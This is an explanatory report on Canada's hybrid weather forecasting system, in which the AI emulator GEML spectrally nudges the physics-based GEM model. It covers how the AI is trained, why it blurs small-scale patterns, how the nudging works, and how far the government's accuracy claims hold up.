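# Canada's Hybrid AI Weather Forecasting Model

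## What Canada announced, and how weather forecasts are made

On 9 April 2026 Environment and Climate Change Canada (ECCC), the federal department that runs the national weather service, announced a global forecasting model that combines artificial intelligence with a traditional physics-based model. Its news release, *Canada to launch hybrid AI weather model to strengthen forecasting* (2026), quoted two cabinet ministers and made several specific promises, including that a six-day forecast from the new model would be as accurate as a five-day forecast from the old one. The Meteorological Service of Canada (2026), the ECCC branch that produces the forecasts, told users of its data that the new model replaced the old one on 26 May, beginning with the run that starts at 12 UTC (8 a.m. in Ottawa).

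The new model is a hybrid of an AI program and ECCC's physics-based model. The AI program predicts large weather patterns, such as broad high- and low-pressure systems. The physics-based model computes the complete forecast, but as it runs, the system continually nudges its large-scale winds and temperatures toward the AI program's predictions. The small-scale detail comes only from the physics-based model.

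### From measurements to a starting point

A forecast begins with measurements. ECCC collects them every day from thousands of monitoring sites in Canada and around the world, according to its *Backgrounders on various weather services*. Weather stations, ships, aircraft and balloons all contribute, but most of the data come from satellites. The intergovernmental European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) receives around 800 million observations a day. After quality control, it makes about 60 million available to its forecasting system, most of them from around 90 satellite instruments, according to *From space to forecast* (2026). Satellites record radiation, from which scientists infer temperature and humidity.

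Canada keeps adding data sources. In 2023, ECCC began using measurements from two private companies, Spire and PlanetIQ, whose satellites pick up navigation signals that have passed through the atmosphere. The Meteorological Service of Canada's *Chronology of changes to the Global Deterministic Prediction System (GDPS)* lists both additions, and most of its other entries are similar.

Even 60 million observations leave gaps, and they don't always agree with one another. Forecasters fill the gaps with a short-range forecast. According to ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026), the centre combines this forecast with the latest observations to produce the analysis, which is the best available estimate of the atmosphere's present state and the starting point for the next forecast. Suppose a forecast made six hours ago predicted that the air a kilometre above a town would now be −10 °C,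 but a balloon there measures −12 °C. The analysis will fall between the two, closer to whichever source tends to have smaller errors, and it will also adjust the temperature at nearby points where nobody launched a balloon.

Meteorologists call this procedure data assimilation. Environment Canada's *Modelling* page describes forecasting as "an endless cycle of data ingestion and analysis", in which the analysis serves twice a day as the starting point for the forecast models. Scientists can also measure a forecast's error by comparing it with the analysis for the day it predicted.

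### GEM and the GDPS

A physics-based model then divides the atmosphere into boxes and takes each box's wind, temperature, pressure and humidity from the analysis. It solves equations for the motion and heat of the air to predict those values a few minutes ahead. It repeats the calculation from each new result until it reaches the end of the forecast. This process is called numerical weather prediction.

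ECCC's physics-based model is GEM, the Global Environmental Multiscale model. ECCC uses it in several systems. The relevant one here is the Global Deterministic Prediction System (GDPS), which covers the whole planet. "Deterministic" means that each run produces a single forecast. A separate ECCC system produces sets of slightly different forecasts, which meteorologists can use to judge how uncertain the outlook is. The Meteorological Service of Canada's *Global Deterministic Prediction System* (2018), the official description of the data, describes a 15 km grid and two runs a day, each reaching ten days ahead, with GEM's atmosphere linked to a model of the ocean and sea ice.

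Syed Husain and colleagues at ECCC, who proposed the hybrid, give more detail in *Leveraging data-driven weather models for improving numerical weather prediction skill* (2024). The GDPS has 84 vertical levels and moves forward 450 seconds at a time, so a ten-day forecast takes 1,920 steps. A 15 km grid over the whole Earth has roughly 2.3 million columns of air, so with 84 levels each step has to update about 190 million boxes.

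Many weather features are smaller than one of those boxes. A single thundercloud can be narrower than 15 km, so GEM cannot compute it from the equations of motion. GEM instead uses separate formulas to estimate how clouds, turbulence, friction and heating affect each box as a whole, and adds those effects at every step.

Lead time is how far ahead a forecast is made, so Monday's forecast for Saturday has a lead time of five days. Scale is the width of a weather pattern, which meteorologists express as a wavelength, the distance in kilometres from one wave crest to the next. The large bends in the upper winds, which can determine whether Ontario gets Arctic or southern air for a week, measure several thousand kilometres, while a squall line is far narrower. A model needs several grid points to trace out a wave, so one with a 15 km grid can't accurately represent 15 km patterns. Husain and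 colleagues put the GDPS's effective resolution, the smallest scale at which it still shows realistic variation, at about 90 to 120 km.

Before the model's raw output becomes a public forecast, statistical software corrects its habitual errors, such as running too warm at a particular site. ECCC installed the current version of this software, PROGNOS, in July 2025. Meteorologists then compare the model output with current observations, focus on possible severe weather in the next two days, and issue alerts when they see a need. The public forecast covers seven days. Environment Canada describes the first two as a fairly detailed sequence of events and the rest as a more general outlook, which includes days five and six, the subject of the government's main accuracy claim. ECCC has not proposed changing the meteorologists' role, and in April it called their judgment "critical" to interpreting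 the results.

This method has improved for sixty years, mostly through finer grids, better use of observations and bigger computers. *From Past to Future* (Corbeil, Fortier and colleagues, 2025), a set of ECCC slides on the department's supercomputers, dates this progress to 1963, when Canadian forecasts were extended from 48 to 72 hours. The global model of 1973 had a resolution of 650 km. The official public forecast reached day seven in 2009, and the GDPS grid went from 25 km to 15 km in 2019. The slides also report that the measured gains are "getting smaller and smaller" while the machines' power consumption climbs. They conclude that "we can't continue throwing CPUs at this problem" and that something has to change.

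### How an AI model learns the weather

Forecasting changed with the arrival of programs that don't solve equations of motion. An AI weather model is a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers (its weights), which takes the current state of the atmosphere and outputs the state a few hours later. It learns regularities from examples of past weather, without being given rules such as that warm air rises or that winds circle a low. Jean-François Caron, an ECCC scientist, said this is "something completely different" from ChatGPT, according to Insurance Business' *AI weather model to land in Canada*. The model's output is data, which meteorologists interpret as they would any other model's.

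The examples come from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past global weather. ECMWF ran its forecasting system over decades of old observations to produce a long series of analyses, which give a complete and consistent picture of the atmosphere even for places and hours without measurements. ERA5's grid points are a quarter of a degree, or about 25 km, apart.

Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, an AI weather model with open code, on ERA5 in this way. ECCC trained its own version of GraphCast, called GEML (Global Environmental eMuLator), which is the AI part of the Canadian hybrid.

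Both work with six variables (temperature, humidity, two components of horizontal wind, vertical wind, and the height of the pressure surfaces) at 13 levels, plus five variables at or near the surface. That makes 83 numbers for each of about a million grid points, or some 86 million for one snapshot of the world's weather. In training, the network starts from one such snapshot and predicts the weather six hours later. The training program compares the prediction with the ERA5 data for that time and averages the squared differences. It then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the average, and repeats the process with another batch of snapshots.

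Separovic, Husain and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Global Weather Prediction at ECCC Using Spectral-Nudging-Based Hybrid NWP-MLWP Modelling* that the first stage of GEML's training took 300,000 rounds of 32 examples each, from 1979 to 2015. But a forecast for next week needs many six-hour steps in a row, and small errors accumulate. So in the next stage the scientists fed the network's output back in as its next input, for two steps at first and finally for twelve, or three days, and trained it on the error across all the steps. They finished with shorter rounds on more recent analyses, first ECMWF's and then ECCC's own.

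This training takes a lot of computing, but running the finished network takes little. It covers ten days in 40 steps, while the GDPS takes 1,920. Husain and colleagues say AI models are orders of magnitude faster and use a fraction of the computing resources.

These AI forecasts still rely partly on physics-based models. ERA5 was produced with a physics-based model, so a network that imitates ERA5 has learned from that model as well as from the observations. An AI forecast also needs a starting point. When ECCC's scientists first tested GraphCast against the GDPS, they started both from the same analysis, which ECCC makes with the help of short GEM forecasts. AI models of this type also predict far fewer variables than the GDPS, which has more than a hundred, and they blur fine detail. ECCC gives both as reasons for keeping GEM.

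### From research paper to launch

ECCC's meteorologists and scientists began installing and testing open-source AI models, including GraphCast, in the fall of 2023. In its *Artificial intelligence integration roadmap for numerical weather and environmental predictions*, the department advised caution and said physics-based models should stay at the core of its systems until an AI system could match their accuracy and dependability. It also called for research on hybrids of the two.

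Husain and colleagues released that research in July 2024, in a paper that proposed steering GEM with GraphCast. They used GraphCast as Google DeepMind had published it, without retraining it, and were already working toward daily use at the Canadian Meteorological Centre. The journal *Weather and Forecasting* published the study in 2025.

By March of that year preparations were "well underway", Separovic, Husain and colleagues (2025) wrote in a conference abstract, *Leveraging Data-Driven Weather Forecasting for Improving Numerical Weather Prediction Skill*. The exact day experimental running began is less clear, but at the launch ECCC wrote that the hybrid had run for testing "for more than a year", which would put the start in the spring of 2025 at the latest.

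In June 2025, the Meteorological Service of Canada added the experimental hybrid's forecasts to its open data, at hourly intervals for the first three and a half days and three-hour intervals after that up to day ten. It also released GEML's own forecasts and told users to expect the switch to the hybrid in 2026. The announcement came in April 2026 and the launch followed in May, somewhat behind the department's earlier schedule.

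Husain said in a television interview that gains of this size usually take seven to ten years, but with AI they took one to one and a half (CP24, *Environment Canada is moving to an AI predictive weather model*, 2026).

### The government's claims

ECCC has made four claims for the hybrid that evidence can test, and their wording deserves some care.

The one about days is the easiest to state. According to the April announcement, the six-day forecast will be as accurate with the hybrid as the five-day forecast was with the traditional model. Forecast errors grow with lead time, so this amounts to saying that the new system takes a day longer to become equally wrong. If E stands for the typical size of the error, the claim is

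E(new system, 6 days) = E(old system, 5 days).

Meteorologists call the extra time, here 24 hours, a predictability gain. The announcement doesn't specify which forecast error this gain refers to. A model that predicts more than a hundred quantities has no single accuracy, and a day's gain in forecasting the pressure pattern five kilometres up doesn't necessarily mean a day's gain in forecasting rainfall in Halifax. ECCC staff have also given other figures. In June 2025, the Meteorological Service of Canada described a gain of about half a day at day seven, with the strongest improvement from day five to day eight. In an interview carried by CP24, Husain gave a figure of half a day to one day. The April announcement also goes further than these statements by promising better accuracy at all time scales, including short-term forecasts.

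ECCC also expects better large-scale accuracy to let it predict major systems "from 8 to over 24 hours earlier", including winter storms, heat waves and atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of very moist air). This could be the same predictability gain in other words, averaged over many ordinary days, or it could mean that a forecaster with the hybrid would have seen a particular blizzard coming that much sooner. The second reading is the one that matters to someone deciding when to close a highway, and testing it requires actual storms. ECCC says it ran the hybrid on past storms. It also expects more confidence in when a given kind of weather will set in and what track a storm will follow.

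The department writes that the hybrid predicts extreme weather, such as strong winds and heat waves, "more accurately" because GEM keeps the small-scale details that AI models tend to miss. That reason fits a comparison with an AI model on its own, but most readers of a news release about a replacement for the old model will assume the comparison is with the old model. That is a different test, because the old model was also GEM and had the same small-scale details.

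When the system launched on 27 May 2026, ECCC called it "the first of its kind in the world". Whether that is true depends on what "kind" means. It could mean any official forecast that uses an AI weather model, or only a global physics-based model that an AI model steers while it runs, in daily use at a national weather centre. A year earlier, the Meteorological Service of Canada had made the more modest claim that the experimental version had "a unique character at the international level" because ECCC had trained the AI component itself.

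## Theory: why AI models predict large patterns well and blur small ones

A week ahead, GraphCast predicts the positions of large bends in the upper winds more accurately than GEM does. But its maps look smeared, with storms that are too weak and winds that are too slow. The smearing comes from the way the network learns, and scientists understand it better than they understand the accuracy.

### The double penalty

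GraphCast learns by reducing its average squared error, which penalizes a forecast more for putting a storm in the wrong place than for leaving it out. Suppose a storm of strength 10 hits one town, but the forecast puts a storm of the same strength over the next town instead. The forecast is off by 10 in both towns, so its squared errors add up to 100 + 100 = 200. A forecast with no storm is off by 10 only in the first town, so its squared errors add up to 100.

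Meteorologists call this the double penalty. Most people would prefer the first forecast to a forecast of calm, since it warns them that a storm is coming and roughly where, but its squared error is twice as large.

Now suppose that the storm is equally likely to hit either town, and nothing in today's weather reveals which. Forecasting a full-strength storm over one town gives a squared error of 0 half the time and 200 the other half, or 100 on average. Forecasting calm also gives 100. Forecasting a storm of strength 5 over both towns is off by 5 at each, whichever one the storm hits, so the squared error is only 25 + 25 = 50. This half-strength forecast has the lowest expected error, even though the weather it describes is certain not to happen. With four equally likely towns, the best forecast is 2.5 over each, with a squared error of 75.

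*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the weather map with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the outcomes still possible, weighted by their probabilities. A network trained on squared error moves toward that average, which is blurry even when each possible map is sharp.

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025) note in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* that the double penalty has long complicated the testing of physics-based models, because a finer grid creates more features that a model can misplace. It doesn't change the forecasts of a physics-based model such as GEM, which solves its equations regardless of the score. But training adjusts a neural network's weights to improve the score, so the penalty also affects its forecasts.

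### Why small patterns suffer most

A position error that barely affects a large pattern can ruin a small one. Garg and colleagues treat a pattern as a wave of height A. If a forecast shifts a wave of length L by a distance d, the average squared error is

A² × [1 − cos(2πd/L)].

Leaving the wave out altogether gives a mean squared error of A²/2. The two errors are equal when d is a sixth of L, so by this measure a full-strength wave is worth forecasting only if its position error is less than a sixth of its wavelength. That limit is about 670 km for a 4,000 km wave and 67 km for a 400 km wave.

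Subich and colleagues found that GraphCast's five-day forecast for Hurricane Ian in September 2022 put the storm within about 125 km of its true position, which is good for that lead time, but made it unrealistically weak. Air currents thousands of kilometres wide steer a hurricane, and GraphCast predicts those well, but it blurs smaller patterns such as the hurricane itself.

Small patterns also become unpredictable sooner, because errors in them grow faster. The blur starts with the finest detail and spreads to larger patterns later in the forecast.

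Large patterns also have an advantage in training because they account for most of the error. In the upper air, the variance of wind and temperature falls roughly with the cube of the wavenumber (the number of waves that fit around the globe), so halving the wavelength cuts the variance per wavenumber to about an eighth. A network trained to reduce its squared error therefore has to get the large patterns right first. The finding that it predicts them better than a model that solves the equations of motion is empirical, and this argument does not explain it. GraphCast's training on its own errors over three days of forecast probably contributes, since GEM has no comparable procedure.

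### Strength and position as two numbers

Scientists split a weather map into waves of different widths, much as a sound can be split into pitches. For each width, they calculate one number for the strength of the forecast's patterns and another for their position.

The first is the spectral amplitude ratio, Γ, which divides the typical size of the forecast's waves at that scale by the typical size of the waves in the analysis. A ratio of 1 means the forecast has the right amount of variation, and 0.5 means its waves are half as large as they should be. The second is the spectral coherence, ρ, which works like a correlation. It is 1 when the crests and troughs are all in the right places and 0 when their positions are unrelated to the real ones. Halving the size of every wave doesn't change the coherence.

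Separovic and colleagues express the squared error at one scale, as a share of the analysis variance there, with these two numbers:

error = (1 − Γ)² + 2Γ(1 − ρ).

The first term is the cost of having the wrong strength. The second is the cost of having waves in the wrong place, and because it includes Γ, weak waves cost less when they are misplaced. With a little algebra the formula becomes

error = (Γ − ρ)² + (1 − ρ²).

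Only the first bracket depends on Γ, and it is zero when Γ = ρ. So for any given coherence, the error is smallest when the forecast's strength equals its coherence. A network that predicts the waves at some scale with a coherence of only 0.5 can still lower its error by forecasting them at half strength.

| Coherence (ρ) | Error at full strength (Γ = 1) | Error at the best strength (Γ = ρ) |
|---|---|---|
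| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 1.60 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

A map with no waves has an error of 1.00. At a coherence of 0.5, a full-strength forecast does no better than this blank map, even though it contains real information about where the crests and troughs will be. The bottom row corresponds to the earlier example of a storm forecast over the wrong town, which has twice the error of forecasting no storm. In the top row, weakening the waves barely reduces the error, which is why large, predictable patterns keep their strength in an AI forecast.

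Subich and colleagues observed this during the training of a coarser version of GraphCast, measuring temperature waves about 400 km long, roughly 1.5 km above the ground. After the first adjustments, the amplitude ratio and the coherence stayed close together. The network first smoothed the waves, then slowly sharpened them as it predicted their positions more accurately. When training moved on to longer forecasts, those forecasts became smoother.

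ECCC's scientists checked another possible cause, blurry training data, in *Leveraging data-driven weather models for improving numerical weather prediction skill*. They found that the ECMWF analyses used in GraphCast's final training have about as much fine-scale variation as ECCC's own analyses.

The network's design isn't the main cause of the blur either. Garg and colleagues ran ten AI models from 30 starting dates. Seven had very different designs but were all trained on squared error, and all seven had lost fine-scale energy by day five. At wavelengths of around 500 km, they typically had less than half the right energy in the height of the pressure surface about 5.5 km up. The three models trained on other scores kept their fine-scale energy. The clearest evidence that squared error causes the blur comes from Subich and colleagues, who removed most of it from GraphCast by training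 the model further with an adjusted score, while the same amount of further training on squared error left it blurry.

### GraphCast against GEM in winter 2022

ECCC compared 60 ten-day forecasts from each model, with both models started from the same ECCC analyses. The scientists defined effective resolution as the scale where the amplitude ratio drops below 0.9, meaning the waves have lost a tenth of their strength.

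GEM's ratio stayed close to 1 throughout the ten days. GraphCast's effective resolution was about 1,000 km after one day, compared with 90 to 120 km for the GDPS. GraphCast's resolution worsened to between 2,500 and 2,700 km by days three to five, then levelled off. By then, the smallest patterns it showed at nearly full strength were around 100 times wider than its 25 km grid spacing. Its forecasts still contained smaller patterns, but they were too weak.

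Subich and colleagues give a figure of 1,250 km for five-day GraphCast forecasts, half the ECCC comparison's number. Their threshold was a 25% loss of energy, which is a 13% loss of amplitude, so the two thresholds are not very different. The larger difference is probably in what they measured. The ECCC comparison removed the seasonal average first and counted only the weather that moves. Mountains and coastlines leave a permanent pattern in temperature and wind, and training does not push an AI model to blur it. Subich and colleagues say that anyone who quotes an effective resolution should ask what it is effective at.

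Totals for the whole map barely show the blur. At day five, GraphCast's temperature variation 1.5 km up was only about 4% too weak overall, but patterns narrower than 100 km had lost nearly half their strength. At the altitude where airliners fly, GraphCast had the most total variation of any model in the comparison because it exaggerated the largest waves, even though it had lost 60% of the variation in patterns narrower than 500 km.

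These results are for GraphCast with Google DeepMind's weights. The version of GEML in the operational hybrid was also trained to minimize squared error, so it should blur in the same way. Separovic and colleagues estimate that it resolves moving weather down to wavelengths of about 2,500 km, or 16 waves around the globe.

The ranking reversed at large scales, where GraphCast had higher coherence than GEM over a broad range of patterns at long lead times. The scientists measured coherence against ECCC's analysis, which GEM helps to produce, so any bias in that analysis should have favoured GEM.

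Averaging possible outcomes can raise a forecast's coherence, although weakening the waves alone can't. A sharp forecast amounts to one of the possible outcomes. If half the variance at some scale is predictable, even a perfect model's sharp forecast would have a coherence of only 0.5 with the weather that follows, while the average of all the possible outcomes would reach 0.71 (the square root of 0.5). Some of GraphCast's lead at long range may therefore come from forecasting something closer to the average, rather than from better predicting how the atmosphere will develop. This may not matter much for steering GEM, since the average is still closer to the truth than a sharp forecast is.

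### The advantage that shrank

ECCC's scientists also compared both models with measurements from weather balloons around the world. At full detail, GraphCast's forecasts of wind, temperature and humidity in the lower and middle atmosphere were generally closer to the measurements than GEM's, but GraphCast did worse above roughly 12 km.

Its advantage in the winter tests was about the same size at most lead times. That is odd if the advantage comes from better large-scale prediction. Two forecasts that start from the same analysis have nearly the same large patterns on the first day, so an advantage in predicting those patterns should take time to grow.

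So the scientists filtered both sets of forecasts to the same level of detail. The filter kept patterns wider than about 2,000 km, removed those narrower than 1,000 km, and partly removed those in between. GraphCast's advantage shrank for every variable, region and lead time. In the middle atmosphere it shrank most over the first three days, and by day five filtering changed the results much less.

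The error formula explains the difference. Suppose both models predict the position of a small pattern with a coherence of 0.5. If GEM predicts the pattern at full strength and GraphCast at half strength, their squared errors are 1.00 and 0.75. GraphCast's error is a quarter lower, even though it places the pattern no more accurately. This advantage disappears once the filter removes such patterns from both forecasts. GraphCast's remaining advantage at day five comes mostly from large patterns, whose positions it predicts more accurately.

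At day five, GraphCast's unfiltered winds were slower than both the balloon measurements and GEM's winds. After filtering removed the small patterns, both models' winds were too slow, with no statistically significant difference between them, so the wind speed that GraphCast lacked relative to GEM was in those patterns.

The filter left some of the variation between 1,000 and 2,500 km. In GraphCast's forecasts, variation at those scales had already lost more than a tenth of its strength by day three, so blurring probably still gave GraphCast a slight advantage in the comparison.

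Researchers have tried other ways of removing this benefit in comparisons with ECMWF's physics-based model. Google DeepMind's own paper, *GraphCast* (2022), blurred each model's forecasts by the amount that would minimise their error. This generally narrowed the gap between the models but rarely changed their ranking.

*Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues, 2025) used the weather that had followed each model's past forecasts to convert its forecasts into probabilities, then scored those probabilities. This method corrects consistent errors, such as always predicting a wind of 15 when the wind will be 20, so they neither help nor hurt a model's score. GraphCast still beat ECMWF's model for surface pressure, temperature and wind at every lead time tested, from one day to ten. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based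 Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to extremes and again found AI models ahead in most settings.

A blurred forecast can therefore still contain the information a user needs. Both studies, though, corrected one quantity at one place at a time, on a grid with points about 165 km apart. Such a correction can indicate that a town's wind will probably be stronger than forecast, but it can't restore the kind of storm GEM computes, in which winds, pressure and rain are consistent with each other.

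### AI models that blur less

Several AI models from 2025 and 2026 avoid most of the blur by making many forecasts from one starting point. Their developers commonly train them with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which judges the forecasts as a set. For a set of forecasts X and an outcome y, the score is

CRPS = average |X − y| − ½ × average |X − X′|,

where X and X′ are two forecasts drawn from the set, and a lower score is better. The first term is the distance from the truth. The second gives credit for variety.

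In the two-town example, if every forecast shows a storm of strength 5 over both towns, each forecast is off by 5 in each town. The forecasts don't differ from each other, so the score is 5 per town. If half the forecasts show a full storm over one town and half show it over the other, the average error is still 5, but two forecasts drawn at random also differ by 5 on average. Subtracting half of that difference gives the sharp forecasts a better score, 2.5 per town.

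Nvidia's model *FourCastNet 3* (2025) and ECMWF's AIFS-ENS both learn in this way, and Garg and colleagues found that both keep their fine-scale energy. A third model, Atlas, instead starts from random noise and refines it into a forecast. It also keeps its energy, but has too much at the finest scales.

A forecast can have the right amount of variation and still be wrong in other ways, since random noise has variation too. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) tested FourCastNet 3, AIFS-ENS and Google DeepMind's GenCast. All three had realistic amounts of energy at each scale, but energy didn't pass from small scales to larger ones as it does in a physics-based model. Small differences between forecasts also grew too slowly at first. The test covered only one starting date, in June 2021, so these results are tentative.

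Sharper forecasts are also less accurate. Separovic and colleagues compared single FourCastNet 3 forecasts with GEML at day five. The FourCastNet 3 forecasts kept the full strength of patterns wider than 400 km, but their coherence was lower than GEML's at every scale. This fits the argument about averages, because each FourCastNet 3 forecast is one possible outcome rather than an average. *Learning to Advect* (2026) describes ECCC's own new model, which is designed to make single forecasts both sharper and more accurate.

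### What to expect from a hybrid

The measurements suggest using a model like GEML to adjust GEM's large patterns and leaving the small ones to GEM. A model like GEML predicts patterns wider than about 2,500 km at nearly the right strength and, at longer lead times, places them more accurately than GEM does. It makes smaller patterns too weak, and pulling GEM toward those would make GEM's forecast blurry too.

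This division limits the hybrid's early gains. In *Leveraging machine learning for improved numerical weather prediction through large-scale spectral nudging*, Husain, Separovic and colleagues expect limited benefits up to about day three, because the two models' large patterns have hardly diverged by then. Improvements should grow after that. The government's promise of better short-term forecasts is therefore the claim that fits the theory least well.

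A hybrid that keeps GEM's small patterns at full strength still incurs the double penalty when it misplaces them, so it is easier to compare with the old GDPS than GraphCast was. If the hybrid and the old GDPS both have amplitude ratios close to 1 and the hybrid has the lower RMSE, blurring can't explain the difference.

The theory doesn't show how large the gain is or whether it improves forecasts of the weather people notice. A more accurately placed trough should improve the forecast of where a winter storm's snow will fall. But a summer thunderstorm may depend more on how warm and damp the air is near the ground, which a correction to the large-scale winds might not change.

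The theory also doesn't give the right strength for the nudging. If GEM has a trough over Manitoba and GEML has it over Ontario, a blend of the two contains two weak troughs, for the same reason that the best forecast for the two towns was half a storm over each. Very gentle nudging leaves GEM's errors in place, while very strong nudging forces GEM to follow a model with different mountains and surface conditions. Moderate nudging can blur the patterns it is meant to improve. ECCC had to find a workable setting by experiment.

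## How the hybrid model works

Scientists proposed spectral nudging in 1996 for models that cover only part of the globe, and regional climate modellers still use it to keep a detailed simulation of one area consistent with the weather around it. The technique needs a reference that supplies the large weather patterns throughout the run. A reconstruction such as ERA5 can be the reference for past weather, but predicting next week's weather requires a forecast that is ready in time and predicts the large patterns better than the model does. According to *Leveraging data-driven weather models for improving numerical weather prediction skill*, nudging had been unworkable for live global forecasts because no such forecast was available. The paper's acknowledgements thank Bertrand Denis, a retired colleague, for speculating that AI forecasts might work as the reference.

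That study steered GEM with Google DeepMind's GraphCast. The operational hybrid uses GEML instead, with nearly the same nudging settings.

### The starting point

For the run that starts at 12 UTC, for example, GEM and GEML both begin from ECCC's analysis for that hour. GEML also needs the 06 UTC analysis because its network takes two snapshots of the atmosphere, six hours apart, as input. A single snapshot shows where a low-pressure system is, and comparing two also shows how fast it is moving and whether it is deepening.

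The other inputs are the height of the land, a map of land and sea, and the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere, which is determined by the date and time. Environment and Climate Change Canada's *GEML 1.0*, the description published with the experimental version, lists no sea-surface temperature, sea ice or soil moisture among the inputs. The research version also ran GEM without its usual ocean and sea-ice model to save computing time, which ECCC's scientists had found reliable in earlier tests.

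In the research version, nudging affected only the ten-day forecast. The short GEM forecasts that help produce the next analysis ran without it. The hybrid and the old GDPS therefore started from identical conditions, so any difference between their forecasts came from the nudging.

### How GEML makes its forecast

GEML has the same architecture as GraphCast, which consists of an encoder, a processor and a decoder. The encoder transfers weather values from about a million points on a latitude-longitude grid to a coarser mesh. The mesh covers the globe more evenly than the grid, whose points crowd together near the poles. It begins as an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces and 12 corners. Splitting every triangle into four, six times over, produces 40,962 mesh points, roughly 110 km apart.

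The processor then works in rounds. In each round, every mesh point receives information from the points it is linked to, and the network's weights determine how to combine it. GraphCast also keeps the coarser meshes' links, the longest of which span about 7,000 km. Information can therefore cross an ocean in one round, while it would take more than 60 using only the shortest links.

Finally, the decoder transfers the result back to the latitude-longitude grid. It outputs the change in each variable over the next six hours, which the program adds to the latest snapshot to produce the forecast for 18 UTC. The next step starts from the 12 UTC analysis and the 18 UTC forecast, and the process repeats until day ten.

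The hybrid model depends on a fairly small set of learned weights. The weights file in Environment and Climate Change Canada's public *geml* repository is 144 megabytes, or about 36 million weights at four bytes each.

| | GEML | GEM in the GDPS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid spacing | about 28 km | about 15 km |
| Vertical levels | 13 | 84 |
| Time step | 6 hours | 450 seconds |
| Steps in ten days | 40 | 1,920 |
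| Output variables | 11 | more than 100 |

The hybrid's output has the same levels, variables and grid as that of the old GDPS because GEM still produces all of it. The hybrid uses three of GEML's 11 variables: temperature and the two components of horizontal wind.

GEML 1.0's precipitation forecasts are wrong, but the hybrid doesn't use them. The European data that ECCC used for the last stage of training GEML 1.0 included a precipitation variable that was always zero, so the network learned to forecast no precipitation. ECCC said in a correction notice that the mistake should not affect the other variables, because precipitation is the only one that GEML predicts without also taking it as an input. The mistake doesn't affect the hybrid's rain and snow either, because GEM's own formulas produce them.

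### Fitting one forecast to the other

GEM needs a reference value at each of its levels and time steps, but GEML provides values at far fewer. The system interpolates vertically from GEML's 13 fixed-pressure levels to GEM's levels, which follow the terrain near the ground and flatten out higher up.

GEM takes 48 steps between one GEML output and the next, and the system interpolates linearly between the two outputs to get a reference for each step. If GEML predicts −20 °C at some location for 18 UTC and −18 °C for midnight UTC, the reference at 21 UTC is −19 °C.

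Straight lines don't suit moving waves very well. Halfway between two outputs, the interpolated wave is the average of the earlier wave and the later one. If the wave has length L and moves a distance d in six hours, averaging multiplies its height by

cos(πd/L).

A pattern moving at 15 metres per second travels 324 km in six hours. Halfway through that interval, interpolation reduces the pattern's height by about 2% if its wavelength is 5,000 km and by about 8% if it is 2,500 km. A 700 km wave would almost vanish. The hybrid nudges large patterns, which interpolation preserves fairly well, but the loss is one reason for not making GEM follow the reference too closely.

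### One step of the hybrid

GEM begins each step with its dynamics, the part that solves the equations of motion. For every grid point, it calculates where the air arriving there was 450 seconds earlier and carries that air's properties to the point. The result is a provisional state of the atmosphere.

The old GDPS passed this provisional state directly to the physics schemes, GEM's separate formulas for processes such as clouds and turbulence. The hybrid nudges the winds and temperatures first. The physics schemes then use the nudged values, so clouds and rain respond to the correction within the same step.

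The nudge itself is a short formula:

F_nudged = F_GEM + ω [F_AI − F_GEM]_large scales

F is one of the nudged variables, such as the west-to-east wind, at one level. The program subtracts GEM's map of F from the AI model's, separates the result into waves of different lengths, and keeps only the long ones. It then multiplies these waves by a small fraction, ω, and adds them to GEM's map.

Suppose GEM is 3 °C colder than GEML at a point above Alberta. The two models place a large trough in different positions, which accounts for 2 °C of the difference. The other 1 °C comes from a narrow band of cold air behind a front, which is present in GEM but blurred away in GEML. The filter keeps the 2 °C and discards the 1 °C, so the nudging shifts GEM's trough toward GEML's position without weakening the front. Ordinary nudging, which has no filter, would act on the full 3 °C and gradually weaken the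 front.

The fraction ω depends on three quantities:

ω = β Δt / τ

Δt is GEM's time step, and τ is the relaxation time, which sets how slowly the nudging acts. β varies with height, from 0 (no nudging) to 1 (full nudging).

With a step of 450 seconds and a relaxation time of 12 hours, or 43,200 seconds, ω is about 0.0104 at full strength. Each nudge therefore closes about 1% of the large-scale gap. If the gap is 4 °C, the first nudge changes GEM's temperature by only 0.04 °C. But GEM takes 96 steps in 12 hours, and if nothing else acts, the remaining gap is

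4 °C × (1 − 0.0104)^96 ≈ 1.5 °C.

After a full day it is about 0.5 °C.

In a real forecast, GEM's equations keep pushing its large patterns away from GEML's while nudging pulls them back, so the two stay close but don't match exactly. If GEM drifts at a steady rate, the gap settles at the size where nudging cancels the drift, which is the drift rate multiplied by the relaxation time τ. For example, a drift of 1 °C a day with a relaxation time of half a day leaves a lasting gap of 0.5 °C.

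### How the correction spreads

GEML influences more than the three variables that the system nudges. Winds carry moisture, so correcting the large-scale winds also changes where the moisture goes. Husain and colleagues compared maps of humidity about 3 km up in a ten-day forecast from February 2022. Although they had not nudged humidity, the hybrid's large-scale pattern was closer to GraphCast's than to the unnudged GEM's. The nudged winds also redistribute air, which changes surface pressure because it depends on the weight of the air above.

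Nudging GEM during the run lets small patterns, such as snow bands, develop around the corrected large ones. It would be simpler to combine the two models' finished maps, taking the large patterns from one and the small patterns from the other, but the patterns might not match. If GEM placed a trough over Manitoba, its snow bands would be there too, and adding them to a map with the trough over Ontario would put snow where nothing is lifting the air. Nudging can also produce a storm that neither model predicts alone, which combining finished maps cannot do.

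GEML influences GEM's forecast but completes its own without any information from it, so GEML can't benefit when GEM predicts something better. But this also makes the AI component easy to replace, since a new model only has to supply winds and temperatures in the same form. Separovic and colleagues therefore expect frequent updates of the AI component to become normal.

### Which variables

ECCC's scientists tested most of the settings by running forecasts with different values. The study that proposed the hybrid describes the results mostly in words, without scores for each rejected option, so readers can follow the reasoning more easily than they can judge how close the rejected options came to the chosen ones.

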